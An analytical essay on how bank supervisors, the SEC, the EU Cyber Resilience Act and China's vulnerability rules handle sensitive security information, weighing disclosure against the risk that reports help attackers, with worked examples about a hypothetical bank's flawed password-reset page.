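Bank supervisors need more than a certificate, because they track individual weaknesses until the bank repairs them. In July 2026 the three US federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) adopted a compromise that lets examiners read the most sensitive documents without routinely taking copies. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives examples of such material: network diagrams, detailed penetration test results, technical details of specific control weaknesses, and succession plans.

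The bank first tells its examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive. The examiners discuss this with the bank and decide how to handle the documents. They can read them on site, view them on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version. If they later decide the agency needs the information for its records, they can obtain it with their superiors' approval. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) confirms that the approach also applies to small community banks.

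An examiner might use a bank laptop to read the tester's full report on the faulty reset page, and write down only "access control, high severity, due 1 June". The agency would then hold a level 2 record, although its examiner had seen level 4 detail. That record would be enough for the examiner to ask in June whether the bank had finished the repair. If the bank claimed that the flaw had always been minor, the examiner could go back to the report or ask for approval to take a copy.

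Reading on site takes longer, and examiners who keep only categories cannot see that four banks have the same faulty product. The bank also keeps the evidence, so a dishonest bank could edit a report between visits. Examiners could easily detect such edits with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. They could record the fingerprint on the first visit and check it on the next.

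Remote reading carries a different risk, because an intruder who takes over an examiner's account might get into several banks' document systems, especially if those systems send login codes to a mailbox the intruder controls. Each bank would at least have a record of what the account opened and could shut off its access. In the OCC breach, by contrast, banks depended on the agency to discover the intrusion and tell them what they had lost.

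The agencies also promised to notify banks of a material compromise within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), counts the 72 hours from discovery. In the statement itself, the 72 hours begin only once the agency reasonably believes that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025, two months after shutting intruders out, the OCC was still working out whose information they had read, so a bank might not have heard any sooner under the statement's wording.

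The Bank Policy Institute, a large-bank trade group that had signed the 2025 letter, welcomed the change. Its *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* argued that the agencies had reduced avoidable risk without making supervision less effective. Whether that is right depends on how often examiners accept a summary when they need the original, and it is too soon after the statement to know.

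SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) goes further than the agencies did. It recommends oral briefings wherever possible for security information, and argues that firms should not share penetration test results externally at all. But a supervisor who only hears about test results cannot check whether the bank left out the worst one. British supervisors receive a redacted account of each CBEST test partly for this reason. The US agencies kept the right to see everything during an examination, which seems the better choice, since most of the added danger comes from storing a copy rather than reading it.

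### Splitting records and deleting them after repair

A supervisor can also divide a record so that neither part is very useful alone. The supervisor might hold the severity, status and due date under a reference number, while the bank keeps the file that links the number to a server. A thief would then have to break into both places to get the full record. CBEST similarly uses code names to protect banks' identities. But the supervisor has to ask the bank which server a number refers to, which could be slow in an emergency that affects many banks.

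SIFMA suggests that a firm and its regulator agree in writing, before the firm sends a document, on who may open it, how long the regulator will keep it, and how the regulator will return or destroy it. If they don't yet know how long the regulator will need the document, they can set dates to reconsider. This addresses a gap in the agencies' July statement, which doesn't commit them to deleting what they already hold.

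How much deletion helps depends on the kind of breach. Suppose a bank reports 40 weaknesses a year and repairs each one after 90 days, so about ten are open at any time. Over 16 years, roughly the period that CISA's files covered, the regulator would collect 640 reports. If it deleted each report after the repair, a thief who copied the archive would find only about ten. Those ten would describe the weaknesses he could still exploit, so deletion would mainly protect the older reports, which might show how the bank's network is laid out or which mistakes the bank tends to repeat.

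An intruder who read a regulator's email for 21 months, as happened at the OCC, would see about 70 of these reports arrive, each describing an unfixed weakness. Deleting each report after the repair would make no difference, because the intruder would already have read it. The only ways to limit what the intruder learns would be to send less detail or to keep the detail out of email.

| Option | What the regulator holds | What a thief could take | Main cost to supervision |
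|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, kept indefinitely | Level 3 or 4, open and repaired | All of it | None |
| Full copies, deleted after repair | Level 3 or 4, open only | The open weaknesses; every new report if he can read the email | Loss of detailed history |
| Split record | Level 2 under a reference number | Types of weakness and due dates | Slower access to detail |
| Reading at the bank | Examiners' notes, about level 2 | The notes | Slower work; hard to compare banks |
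| Oral briefing | Notes at level 1 or 2 | The notes | No document to check |
| Certification | Level 0 | Almost nothing | No view of quality or of individual repairs |

Agencies could start by eliminating copies that serve no purpose. SIFMA's 2025 letter reports that bank staff received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated requests from other agencies. This is the industry's own count, but if it is even roughly right, agencies could hold fewer copies by sharing access to one, without weakening supervision.

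Deletion is a problem if it removes a bank's history. An examiner who sees only the open weaknesses cannot tell that a bank has missed its last six repair dates, the kind of habit that mattered at Equifax. Once the agency had verified a repair, it could delete the technical detail and keep the category, the due date and the date the bank finished. Those three entries would show the habit but be of very little use to an attacker.

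## The US securities regulator and remediation status

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects reports for investors, so it publishes them under the company's name, and attackers can read them as soon as shareholders do. The SEC therefore cannot lower its roadmap risk by holding fewer copies or by reading documents at the company, and the only protection is to leave information out of the reports. In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring listed companies to disclose whether they had finished dealing with a serious cyber incident. It dropped that requirement in 2023, after companies warned that the disclosure would help attackers.

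The rule covers incidents rather than weaknesses, so the bank would not have to file a report about its faulty password-reset page if nobody had exploited it. Once an attacker has used the page to take over an administrator's account, a filing about the break-in could also reveal that the page has not been fixed.

### The 2022 proposal

The SEC issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and 2018, but its staff found that companies followed it unevenly. Some estimated the cost of an incident and explained their repairs, while others wrote very little. The staff also saw press reports of incidents that companies had left out of their filings.

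Outside reviews found similar problems. The SEC (2022) cited a 2019 report by the rating agency Moody's, which found that the industries with the most high-profile incidents disclosed the least. The accounting firm EY read the filings of 76 of the largest US companies in 2020 and found modest increases in most kinds of cyber disclosure. A 2021 report by the National Association of Corporate Directors and others concluded that the average company gave investors too little detail to judge its risks or see what it had done about them. These reviews mainly looked at how companies describe their risks and oversight, so they are weaker evidence about reports of particular incidents.

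The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to one, with Hester Peirce dissenting, according to Tonkovic (2022), in *SEC proposes to mandate cybersecurity disclosures by public companies*. A company would have had to report five things about a material incident, as far as it knew them:

- when it discovered the incident, and whether the incident was ongoing
- the nature and scope of the incident, in brief
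- whether anyone had stolen, altered, accessed or misused data
- the effect on the company's operations
- whether it "has remediated or is currently remediating the incident"

Companies would have updated the last item in later quarterly and annual reports, so investors could have followed the repair. The SEC said in its commentary that it did not expect companies to publish technical details that would hinder their response.

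### The objections and the investors' reply

The SEC received more than 150 comment letters, most of them mainly about incident reporting. Critics said a filing could help attackers in several ways. An intruder still inside the network would learn that the company had noticed him, and could hide or move before the company removed him. Other attackers might learn of the weakness and try to exploit it at the same company, or at other companies too, especially if the flaw was in a widely used service.

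Ten letters objected specifically to disclosing whether the company had finished its repairs. Two came from SIFMA and a group that included the Bank Policy Institute, both of which later asked bank regulators to delete penetration test results from their files. Five letters, mostly from energy and software trade groups, argued that the whole filing would be detailed enough to guide attackers. The Consumer Technology Association argued that companies might stop warning each other about threats, because someone could later use those warnings to question what they had told investors.

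The California public employees' pension fund, the Council of Institutional Investors and the advocacy group Better Markets supported the proposal. They argued that companies disclosed too little for investors to make informed decisions. Better Markets added that prompt disclosure would leave insiders less time to trade on what they knew.

The SEC also cited evidence that late reports can leave shares mispriced, and that people who know of an incident can profit by trading before it becomes public. Secrecy can therefore also help attackers, who can bet against the company's shares before investors learn of the break-in.

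### What the SEC removed

The SEC adopted the final rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). In the published rule, the SEC (2023) agreed that it should avoid "empowering threat actors with actionable information" and shifted the focus of the filing from the details of the incident to its effect on the company.

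| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and scope | Brief description | Material aspects, including timing |
| Whether the incident is ongoing | Required | Dropped |
| Whether anyone took or altered data | Required | No separate item; the company may still need to mention it if material |
| Effect | On operations | Material impact, or reasonably likely impact, including on finances |
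| Remediation status | Required, with later updates | Dropped |
| Technical detail that would hinder the response | Excused in the commentary | Excused in the form's instructions |

The change in the last row is smaller than it may appear, because the SEC had given the same assurance in 2022. Under the new instruction, a company need not disclose technical information about its response, systems or potential vulnerabilities "in such detail as would impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident". (The "registrant" is the company that files.) Read literally, this protects only the filing company's own response. A company that had already fixed its server could not use the instruction to withhold a flaw that other firms still had, although the rule would seldom require so much detail.

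Dropping the remediation item may also protect companies less than it seems to. A company that has shut the intruders out has a good reason to say so, since the news reassures investors. If most such companies do, readers can guess that a company that doesn't mention containment probably hasn't achieved it. This guess is less reliable than a mandatory disclosure, because a cautious lawyer might leave out any mention of containment even after the intruders are gone.

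Investors lost a way to check on repairs, because a company no longer has to amend its filing when a repair is finished. It must still do so when it learns required information that it did not know at first, such as the cost. The rule also gives the SEC no role in the repair itself, so any pressure has to come from shareholders, customers and lawsuits. A bank supervisor who learns that a server is still exposed can demand a date for the repair, whereas shareholders can apply pressure only indirectly, for example by selling their shares, which may embarrass management. The SEC's decision not to require repair status is therefore fairly easy to defend, since publishing it would have helped attackers somewhat and sped up repairs only indirectly.

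The SEC refused to let companies keep an ongoing incident secret until they had contained it. It accepted that a filing might tip off an intruder, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk. It also pointed out that some companies already disclosed incidents while still dealing with them.

### Four business days

A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing the meeting of the board committee that decides and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time.

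Suppose the bank is a listed US company and finds in the server's logs on Monday 2 March 2026 that a stranger has reset an administrator's password. It spends a week working out which payment files the intruder opened, and decides on Wednesday 11 March that the incident is material. The filing is due on Tuesday 17 March. If the vendor needs 90 days from 2 March to produce a patch, the public will learn of the break-in 75 days before the patch exists.

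Several commenters wanted the countdown to the filing deadline to start only after containment. The security company Rapid7 wrote that companies can contain and mitigate the vast majority of incidents within 30 days, so a delay of that length would often have been enough. The value of a delay for our bank depends on how much the filing helps a second attacker. Suppose the filing doubles the daily chance of another break-in from 0.1% to 0.2%, as the earlier example assumed for a leaked category. Over the 75 days, the chance of a second break-in would be about 13.9% with the filing and 7.2% without it. Postponing the filing by 30 days would lower the chance from 13.9% to about 11.3%. If the bank blocks the reset page on 2 March, the filing makes very little difference.

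Other commenters suggested letting companies wait until their next quarterly report to disclose incidents. The SEC replied that two companies with similar incidents could then report them at about the same time, even if one had decided its incident was material weeks or months before the other. The first company's investors would have waited much longer for the news.

A few commenters proposed that a company first file a confidential report, which the SEC would unseal after any police investigation. The SEC would then have had to protect a store of secret reports, a problem the OCC later had with its email. Another agency, CISA, does collect incident reports in confidence. A 2022 law directed it to write rules requiring companies in critical sectors to report incidents within 72 hours, and it may publish that information only in anonymized form. Some critics argued that the SEC would defeat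 the law's purpose by making companies publish the same events. The SEC answered that CISA's reports help the government respond to attacks, whereas its own rule informs investors.

### Delay by the Attorney General

A company can generally postpone a filing only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can extend it by a further 60 days, but only for national security. After that, the company would need a special order from the SEC. Telecom companies can also delay a filing briefly to comply with a separate rule on customer data.

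With these delays, our bank's deadline would move from 17 March to 16 April, then 16 May, and finally 15 July. Only the last date falls after the vendor's patch, and the bank would need a national security reason to reach it. Harm to the bank itself does not count. Microsoft and others had asked the SEC to give companies more say over timing when early disclosure would do more harm than good, but it declined.

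Banking groups wanted their own regulators to be able to grant a delay in disclosure, and others wanted the Defense Department or state police to have that power. The SEC made the Attorney General the single point of contact and left other agencies to make their case there. The law firm Hunton doubted that this would work within four business days because, in its experience with state breach laws, police agencies seldom if ever put requests for delay in writing.

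The Justice Department approved a delay for AT&T in May 2024 and again in June. In a July filing, the company reported that intruders had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers from another company's cloud platform. AT&T filed about 12 weeks after learning of the theft. By then it had closed the intruders' way in, so it could report the repair without helping anyone repeat the attack.

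### A filing during an attack

The clothing company V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, filed while still recovering from an intrusion. It detected the intruders on 13 December 2023 and reported them on 18 December, the day the filing duty began for most companies. Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident* (2023) explains that smaller companies had until June 2024.

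V.F. reported that the intruders had encrypted some of its systems and stolen data, including personal data. Its shops were open and most of its websites were taking orders, but it was having trouble fulfilling them. It expected a material impact on its operations until it had finished recovering, and did not yet know the full extent of the incident.

The filing did not reveal how the intruders got in, which systems they had encrypted or which products were at fault. A new attacker would have learned only that V.F.'s security staff were busy and that some of its systems were down, which is about level 1 on the five-level scale. The original intruders already knew how they got in, but they could have learned from the filing how badly they had hurt the business. This matters because a company that cannot ship orders a week before Christmas is under pressure to pay a ransom.

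V.F. also revealed that its recovery was unfinished, although the SEC had dropped that item. This would have been hard to leave out because the company had to describe the incident's likely impact, which depended on how long its systems stayed down.

### The ransomware group that complained

In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, tried to use the rule against one of its victims. It claimed to have stolen data from MeridianLink, which sells software to banks and credit unions. It then published what appeared to be a complaint it had sent to the SEC, accusing the company of failing to report the breach within four business days.

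The complaint was wrong about the law, because the filing duty would not take effect until 18 December, and even then the four days would run from the company's decision that the incident was material, not from the break-in. MeridianLink confirmed the incident but said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its main platforms.

The tactic could still work on other victims. Ransomware groups often threaten to publish stolen data, and the rule lets them also threaten to report the company to its regulator. This threat is strongest against a company that is hiding a material incident, so prompt disclosure takes away some of the attackers' leverage, even if they can learn from the filing how much damage they have done.

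### The rule in late 2026

*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that banking groups want the SEC to scrap the rule and Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information. Both positions fit their complaints about the OCC's files, since in each case they would lose less if they could choose what to share and with whom. If the rule were scrapped, investors would lose the one report that does not depend on a company's willingness to share.

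The SEC is now more sympathetic to such requests. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to cut the cost of being a listed company. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on non-financial disclosure. Those rules include a requirement, adopted in 2023, that companies describe each year how they manage cyber risks and who oversees the work. The four-day duty is in Form 8-K, so changes to Regulation S-K would not necessarily affect it.

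In September, National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* predicted that the next proposals would cover executive pay, shareholder votes and the resale of restricted shares. A&O Shearman's November account does not list the incident rule among the SEC's targets either. The rule therefore seems to have survived until November, though it may not be safe. Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure. The four-day duty already meets that standard, which could make it harder to attack than rules that require the same details from every company.

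Another of his proposals shows why the choice of form matters. In May the SEC proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, though they would still have to meet the Form 8-K deadlines, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates*. If the SEC had moved incident disclosures into quarterly reports in 2023, as some commenters wanted, investors might now have to wait more than six months to learn of an incident. Our bank could have patched its server long before then, so the report would have done little to help an attacker. But shareholders would have traded for half a year without knowing about the break-in.

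## Vulnerability reports to governments in the EU and China

The SEC, bank supervisors and energy regulators receive reports mostly from organisations that run vulnerable systems. The EU and China also require reports from the companies that make the vulnerable products, and one such report can describe a flaw in thousands of customers' systems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell EU authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to report a flaw to a ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Critics of both rules worry that thieves could steal the reports and that governments could use them for their own attacks.

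### The three EU reports

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 took effect earlier. Under that article, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 2*, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must simultaneously notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CSIRT is normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. ENISA runs the platform that manufacturers use to file.

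Suppose the vendor of the bank's file-transfer server is based in the EU. At 9:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, the vendor learns from a customer's logs that a stranger has used the password-reset page to take over an account. The vendor needs 90 days to write a patch. The contents below combine Article 14 with the list of required fields in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

| Report | Deadline | Main contents | Vendor's date | Disclosure level |
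|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Manufacturer, product, a title, and the EU countries where the product is on sale, if known | 3 November, 9:00 | Product named, but not the type of weakness |
| Vulnerability notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General nature of the flaw and the exploit, measures taken, measures users can take | 5 November, 9:00 | Between 2 and 3 |
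| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Description, severity and impact, details of the update, anything known about the attacker | 14 February 2027, counting from the patch | 3 |

None of the three reports has to include steps to reproduce the attack. In the second report, the vendor also indicates how sensitive it considers the information.

The final report could be due before the patch exists. The 14 days start when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, which, read literally, could include advice to customers. If the vendor told its customers on 4 November to block outside access to the reset page, it would have to submit the final report by 18 November, 74 days before the patch. The final report must describe "the security update or other corrective measures", so the drafters probably had patches in mind, but a cautious vendor might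 not want to rely on that.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in that could let an intruder insert malicious code into the vendor's updates. The first two deadlines are the same as for vulnerabilities, and the final report is due a month after the second one.

The vendor must also tell affected customers, and where appropriate all customers, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national teams may tell them instead. These warnings limit how long the flaw can stay secret, because a message to thousands of customers will probably reach some attackers.

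### Flaws that nobody is known to have exploited

The duty to report depends on evidence of an attack. In its October guidance, ENISA quotes the law's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The bank's tester had permission and was not malicious. If no one but the tester had exploited the reset page, the vendor would have nothing to report under Article 14.

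The earlier break-even example suggests a good reason for this limit. The highest acceptable chance of a leak was about 4.3% for a flaw that attackers rarely tried and about 57% for one where they were already active. The Act therefore concentrates on the flaws that attackers would learn least about from a leak.

A manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must report the exploitation, even if it has known about the flaw for five years and sold the product long before the Act. But according to ENISA, which cites the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer need not report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September 2026.

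The evidence requirement gives a vendor some reason not to look closely for attacks, since a company that seldom asks for its customers' logs will find less evidence and have fewer reports to file. A company may also disagree with an authority about when a suspicion became reliable evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) reports that the law firm DLA Piper advised clients to write down in advance how they would decide that they were aware.

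Article 15 allows anyone to report an unexploited flaw voluntarily. ENISA's platform could not accept these reports in October, so researchers had to submit them directly to a national team.

### When a national team can delay sharing

The team that receives a notification must normally pass it on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is sold. It may also give some information to the authorities that enforce product rules. All 27 member states have designated a team, so a notification about a widely sold product could reach 27 teams and ENISA.

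The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the first team can wait. The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions on handling must be insufficient to control that risk. One of four conditions must also apply:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a patch or effective user guidance within 72 hours.
- The notification contains enough information to build a working attack.
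- The team can tell the others enough to protect users without sharing the whole notification.
- The team heard of the flaw while acting as a trusted go-between in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

The first kind of delay ends after 72 hours even if the manufacturer has not delivered. The second and third last until an effective measure is available, so our vendor's notification could stay with one national team until late January if user guidance did not solve the problem. The Commission's example of a notification that might reveal too much concerns a program whose vulnerable version differs only slightly from an earlier, safe version, so that an attacker could compare the two.

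The regulation also covers breaches at the authorities. A team can withhold notifications from a counterpart whose systems an intruder has entered, or whose security it has good reason to consider inadequate. A team can also stop sharing reports through the platform if ENISA announces a breach that casts doubt on the platform's confidentiality. US banks had to improvise similar restrictions after the theft of the OCC's email. Withholding reports from a government that has not suffered a known breach may be awkward, since it would imply that an EU partner's security is inadequate.

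ENISA usually sees the full notification. A manufacturer can ask to limit ENISA's access only in the 72-hour notification, and only on one of three grounds set out in the official text on EUR-Lex. These are that attackers are known to have exploited the flaw only in the country whose team received the notification, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high security risk. ENISA then learns only which product is affected and the general nature of the exploit until the national team releases the rest. ENISA can recommend release if it sees a risk to the whole EU market, but the national team decides.

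The number of recipients matters less for an exploited flaw than for a secret one. If each of the 28 organisations had an independent 0.2% chance of losing the notification before the repair, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 5.5%. That is above the 4.3% limit for a flaw attackers rarely tried, but far below the 57% limit for one they were already using.

However, the 57% limit assumes that the report shortens the repair from 90 days to 60, and a response team may not be able to achieve that because it does not supervise the vendor as a bank supervisor supervises a bank. If the report saved only five days, the limit would fall to about 8.5%, or roughly 0.3% for each organisation. The calculation also leaves out other ways the teams can help, such as warning hospitals or power companies to disconnect the product while they wait for a patch.

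### The platform's first weeks

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), ENISA had published the address only the day before. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that manufacturers have to type notifications into a web form because the first version does not connect to their software. The platform was available only in English.

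The platform miscalculated the deadline for the second report. It counted 48 hours from when the vendor submitted the first report, but the law counts 72 hours from when the vendor became aware. If our vendor filed its early warning two hours after becoming aware, the platform would show the next report as overdue after 50 hours, 22 hours too soon. The error would confuse a careful vendor but would not change its legal deadline, and ENISA promised to correct it in a later release.

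If the platform is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait until it works again. In urgent cases they can contact their national team directly, but they must still file afterwards. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid stray copies in email, but a few hours may matter most when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

A manufacturer can have up to 21 representatives on the platform, and each can see every notification the manufacturer has submitted. ENISA requires representatives to log in with a password and a second factor. An intruder who got past both on one representative's account could still read about every exploited flaw the manufacturer had reported, without breaking into ENISA or a national team.

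In October, ENISA had not given a count of notifications in its guidance or on its platform page, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which recorded an upgrade on 20 October. Its first trend report is due within 24 months of the start of reporting. CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws in the United States gives a rough idea of the likely volume. ComplexDiscovery reports that CISA added 19 entries in the ten days to 4 September, a rate of about 700 a year. Ten days is a short period, though, not all of those products are necessarily on sale in the EU, and many of the flaws would have had patches. If the European figure is similar, ENISA's platform will hold hundreds of reports within a year, but only some will describe flaws that are still unfixed.

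It is also unclear how strictly authorities will enforce the duty at first. Mondaq's legal alert *It's LIVE* (2026) describes it as enforceable from 11 September. ComplexDiscovery notes that the article on penalties does not start early, and concludes that the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, apply only from 11 December 2027. Both views can be right if authorities can demand a report before then but cannot yet impose those fines. Small manufacturers will still have to meet the 24-hour deadline but will not face such fines for missing it.

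### What the critics said in 2023

Article 11 of the Commission's original text, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), would have required manufacturers to send ENISA "details concerning that vulnerability" within 24 hours. ENISA would then have forwarded them to the national teams, unless it had security reasons not to.

In 2023, fifty security professionals, including people from Arm, Google and Trend Micro, signed an open letter against the reporting rule. Dark Reading's *Security Pros Warn That EU's Vulnerability Disclosure Rule Is Risky* summarises their argument that the 24-hour deadline was too short and that attackers could use the reported flaws before organisations could fix them. The signatories called the provisions "counterproductive". Some security professionals also feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance.

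The Cybersecurity Tech Accord made similar objections and also complained that reporting would occupy a vendor's staff when they should be working on the patch. Its head of secretariat added that every extra place that stores information about a flaw is another possible point of failure. Ashton-Hart (2023), in *Mandates for extensive vulnerability reporting undermine cybersecurity*, gave the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that stole information on unpatched flaws from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers later used this information to cause billions of dollars of damage.

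That case shows how useful a government's collection can be to a thief, but the NSA's was more dangerous than ENISA's is likely to be. The NSA had working attack tools for flaws it had kept from the vendors. ENISA's platform receives descriptions of flaws that the vendors know about and at least one attacker has used. A thief would have to do more work to turn a description into an attack, and would have less time to use it.

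The Tech Accord's main argument is also weaker against this law than against mandatory reporting in general. The group objected to reporting flaws before a patch exists or before attackers are exploiting them. Even the 2022 proposal covered only exploited flaws, so only the objection about patches still applies, because our vendor must file its first two reports about three months before its patch is ready.

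The final text at least partly addresses several of the other points. The 24-hour deadline remains, but the first report now requires little beyond the product's name, and the vendor has another two days to describe the flaw. National teams can delay sharing reports, whereas the Tech Accord wanted fewer recipients from the start. Researchers who report an unexploited flaw to a vendor do not trigger a government report. If attackers later exploit the flaw, a team that is helping to coordinate its disclosure can delay sharing the report. These changes should remove much of researchers' reason to stop contacting vendors.

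The early warning may still help attackers. John A. Smith, the chief executive of a security company, told Dark Reading that knowing a flaw exists could be enough to prompt attackers to search for it. An attacker who read "file-transfer server, exploited vulnerability" would know where to look, particularly if he had an AI model that could search the code. This risk is hard to avoid, because other national teams need to know which product is affected to check whether their hospitals use it.

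The EU rules do least to address the fear that governments will misuse reports. Callie Guenther, another expert interviewed by Dark Reading, wanted an explicit ban on using reported flaws for surveillance or attacks, but neither Article 14 nor the delegated regulation contains one. The essential-interests ground could even help a government keep a report from ENISA for a time, although the manufacturer has to invoke it. The duty to inform customers offers some protection, because a flaw is less useful to an intelligence service once potential targets know to block it.

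### China's two-day rule

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the police ministry and the country's internet regulator issued them jointly. A company that provides network products must report a flaw in one of them to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning about it. The report must cover the product's model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do. This is level 3 disclosure, and it is required even when there is no sign of an attack.

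If our vendor also sold its server in China and learned of the faulty reset page from the bank's tester on 2 November, it would have to tell the ministry by 4 November. Article 14 would not require it to tell anyone in the EU, because nobody had exploited the page. The ministry would then hold a description of the flaw for 88 days before the patch. With the assumed rates from the earlier example, the chance of exploitation in that time would be about 8% if the report stayed secret and 83% if it reached attackers on the first day.

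Under the rule, researchers also generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the manufacturer. A Chinese researcher could therefore warn a German vendor about a flaw in its server, but could not warn a German response team or a foreign bank that used the server. The government learns of the flaw through the vendor's report, while foreign defenders have to wait.

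### Whether the reports reach hackers

Under the rule, the industry ministry's platform shares reports with a notification centre for the police and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. The rule does not name the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that Western governments blame for many hacking campaigns.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that CNCERT/CC shared vulnerability reports with partner organisations, and that one of them belonged to the Ministry of State Security. Others included the security company Beijing Topsec and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both with past links to military hacking. People involved in attacks could therefore have seen flaws that companies had reported under the rule.

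This is fairly good evidence of access, but it does not show what the recipients did with the reports. The study did not trace any flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. An intelligence service may also have defensive reasons to see such reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, helps companies repair flaws and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

Microsoft reported in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days over the previous year. It judged that the increase probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. Microsoft can observe attacks on a very large number of systems, so its account of the increase deserves some weight, but its explanation rests mainly on timing. SolarWinds patched one of Microsoft's examples, a flaw in its file-transfer product Serv-U, in July 2021, before the rule took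 effect. Chinese agencies also had other ways to obtain flaws, because China had many skilled researchers and its government had kept them out of foreign hacking contests since 2018.

Together, the two sources make it likely that the intelligence service can read at least some of the reports, and plausible that it uses them. A vendor can reasonably treat this as a serious risk without proof, because it can't see who opens its report, and hackers who exploit an unknown flaw have no reason to reveal where they learned about it.

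### Log4j and China's defence of the rule

In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese computing company, as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had failed to report a severe flaw in Log4j promptly. Log4j is a free component that thousands of programs use to record events. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry said it learned of the flaw on 9 December, from other organisations.

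Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, Alibaba Cloud was right to tell the maintainers first. If it had also told the ministry within two days, the ministry would have known by 26 November, about two weeks before Apache announced a fix. The sanction was mild, since the company lost a partnership but was not fined, but other Chinese companies could easily see what the ministry expected. The sanction also suggests that the ministry wanted reports about other people's software, although the two-day duty applies to a provider's own products. Alibaba Cloud may have used Log4j in its products, in which case a report on it would have been closer to what the duty covers.

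Chinese authorities present the rule as protective. Its stated purpose is to standardise how people find, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. It forbids anyone to use flaws to endanger network security, and requires manufacturers to repair flaws promptly and inform users who need to act. Chinese officials regularly deny that their government hacks foreign systems.

Part of this defence is reasonable. The ban on early publication resembles normal practice among Western researchers, and a ministry that had learned of the Log4j vulnerability in November could have prepared telecom companies for the patch. Those aims do not justify making foreign defenders wait for information that the ministry receives early. They also do not require an intelligence service to see the technical details before a fix exists, unless the service has a defensive role that the government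 could describe.

### What separates the two designs

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | The company learns of the flaw |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a measure is available | Two days |
| First recipients | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |
| Detail before a patch | Product and general nature of the flaw, sometimes more | Version and technical characteristics |
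| Onward sharing | Other national teams, with grounds for delay | The police and the national response team, with further access for partners |
| Sharing with foreign defenders | No comparable ban | Forbidden before publication, except with the manufacturer |

The difference in what triggers a report probably matters most. Suppose a company finds 50 flaws in its products each year, attackers have exploited one of them, and the average repair takes 60 days. EU authorities would receive one report, while the Chinese ministry would receive all 50. At any time, the ministry would have about eight of the company's unpatched flaws on file, most of them perhaps unknown to any attacker. Its collection would be much more useful than the EU's to an agency that wanted to break into the systems of the company's customers.

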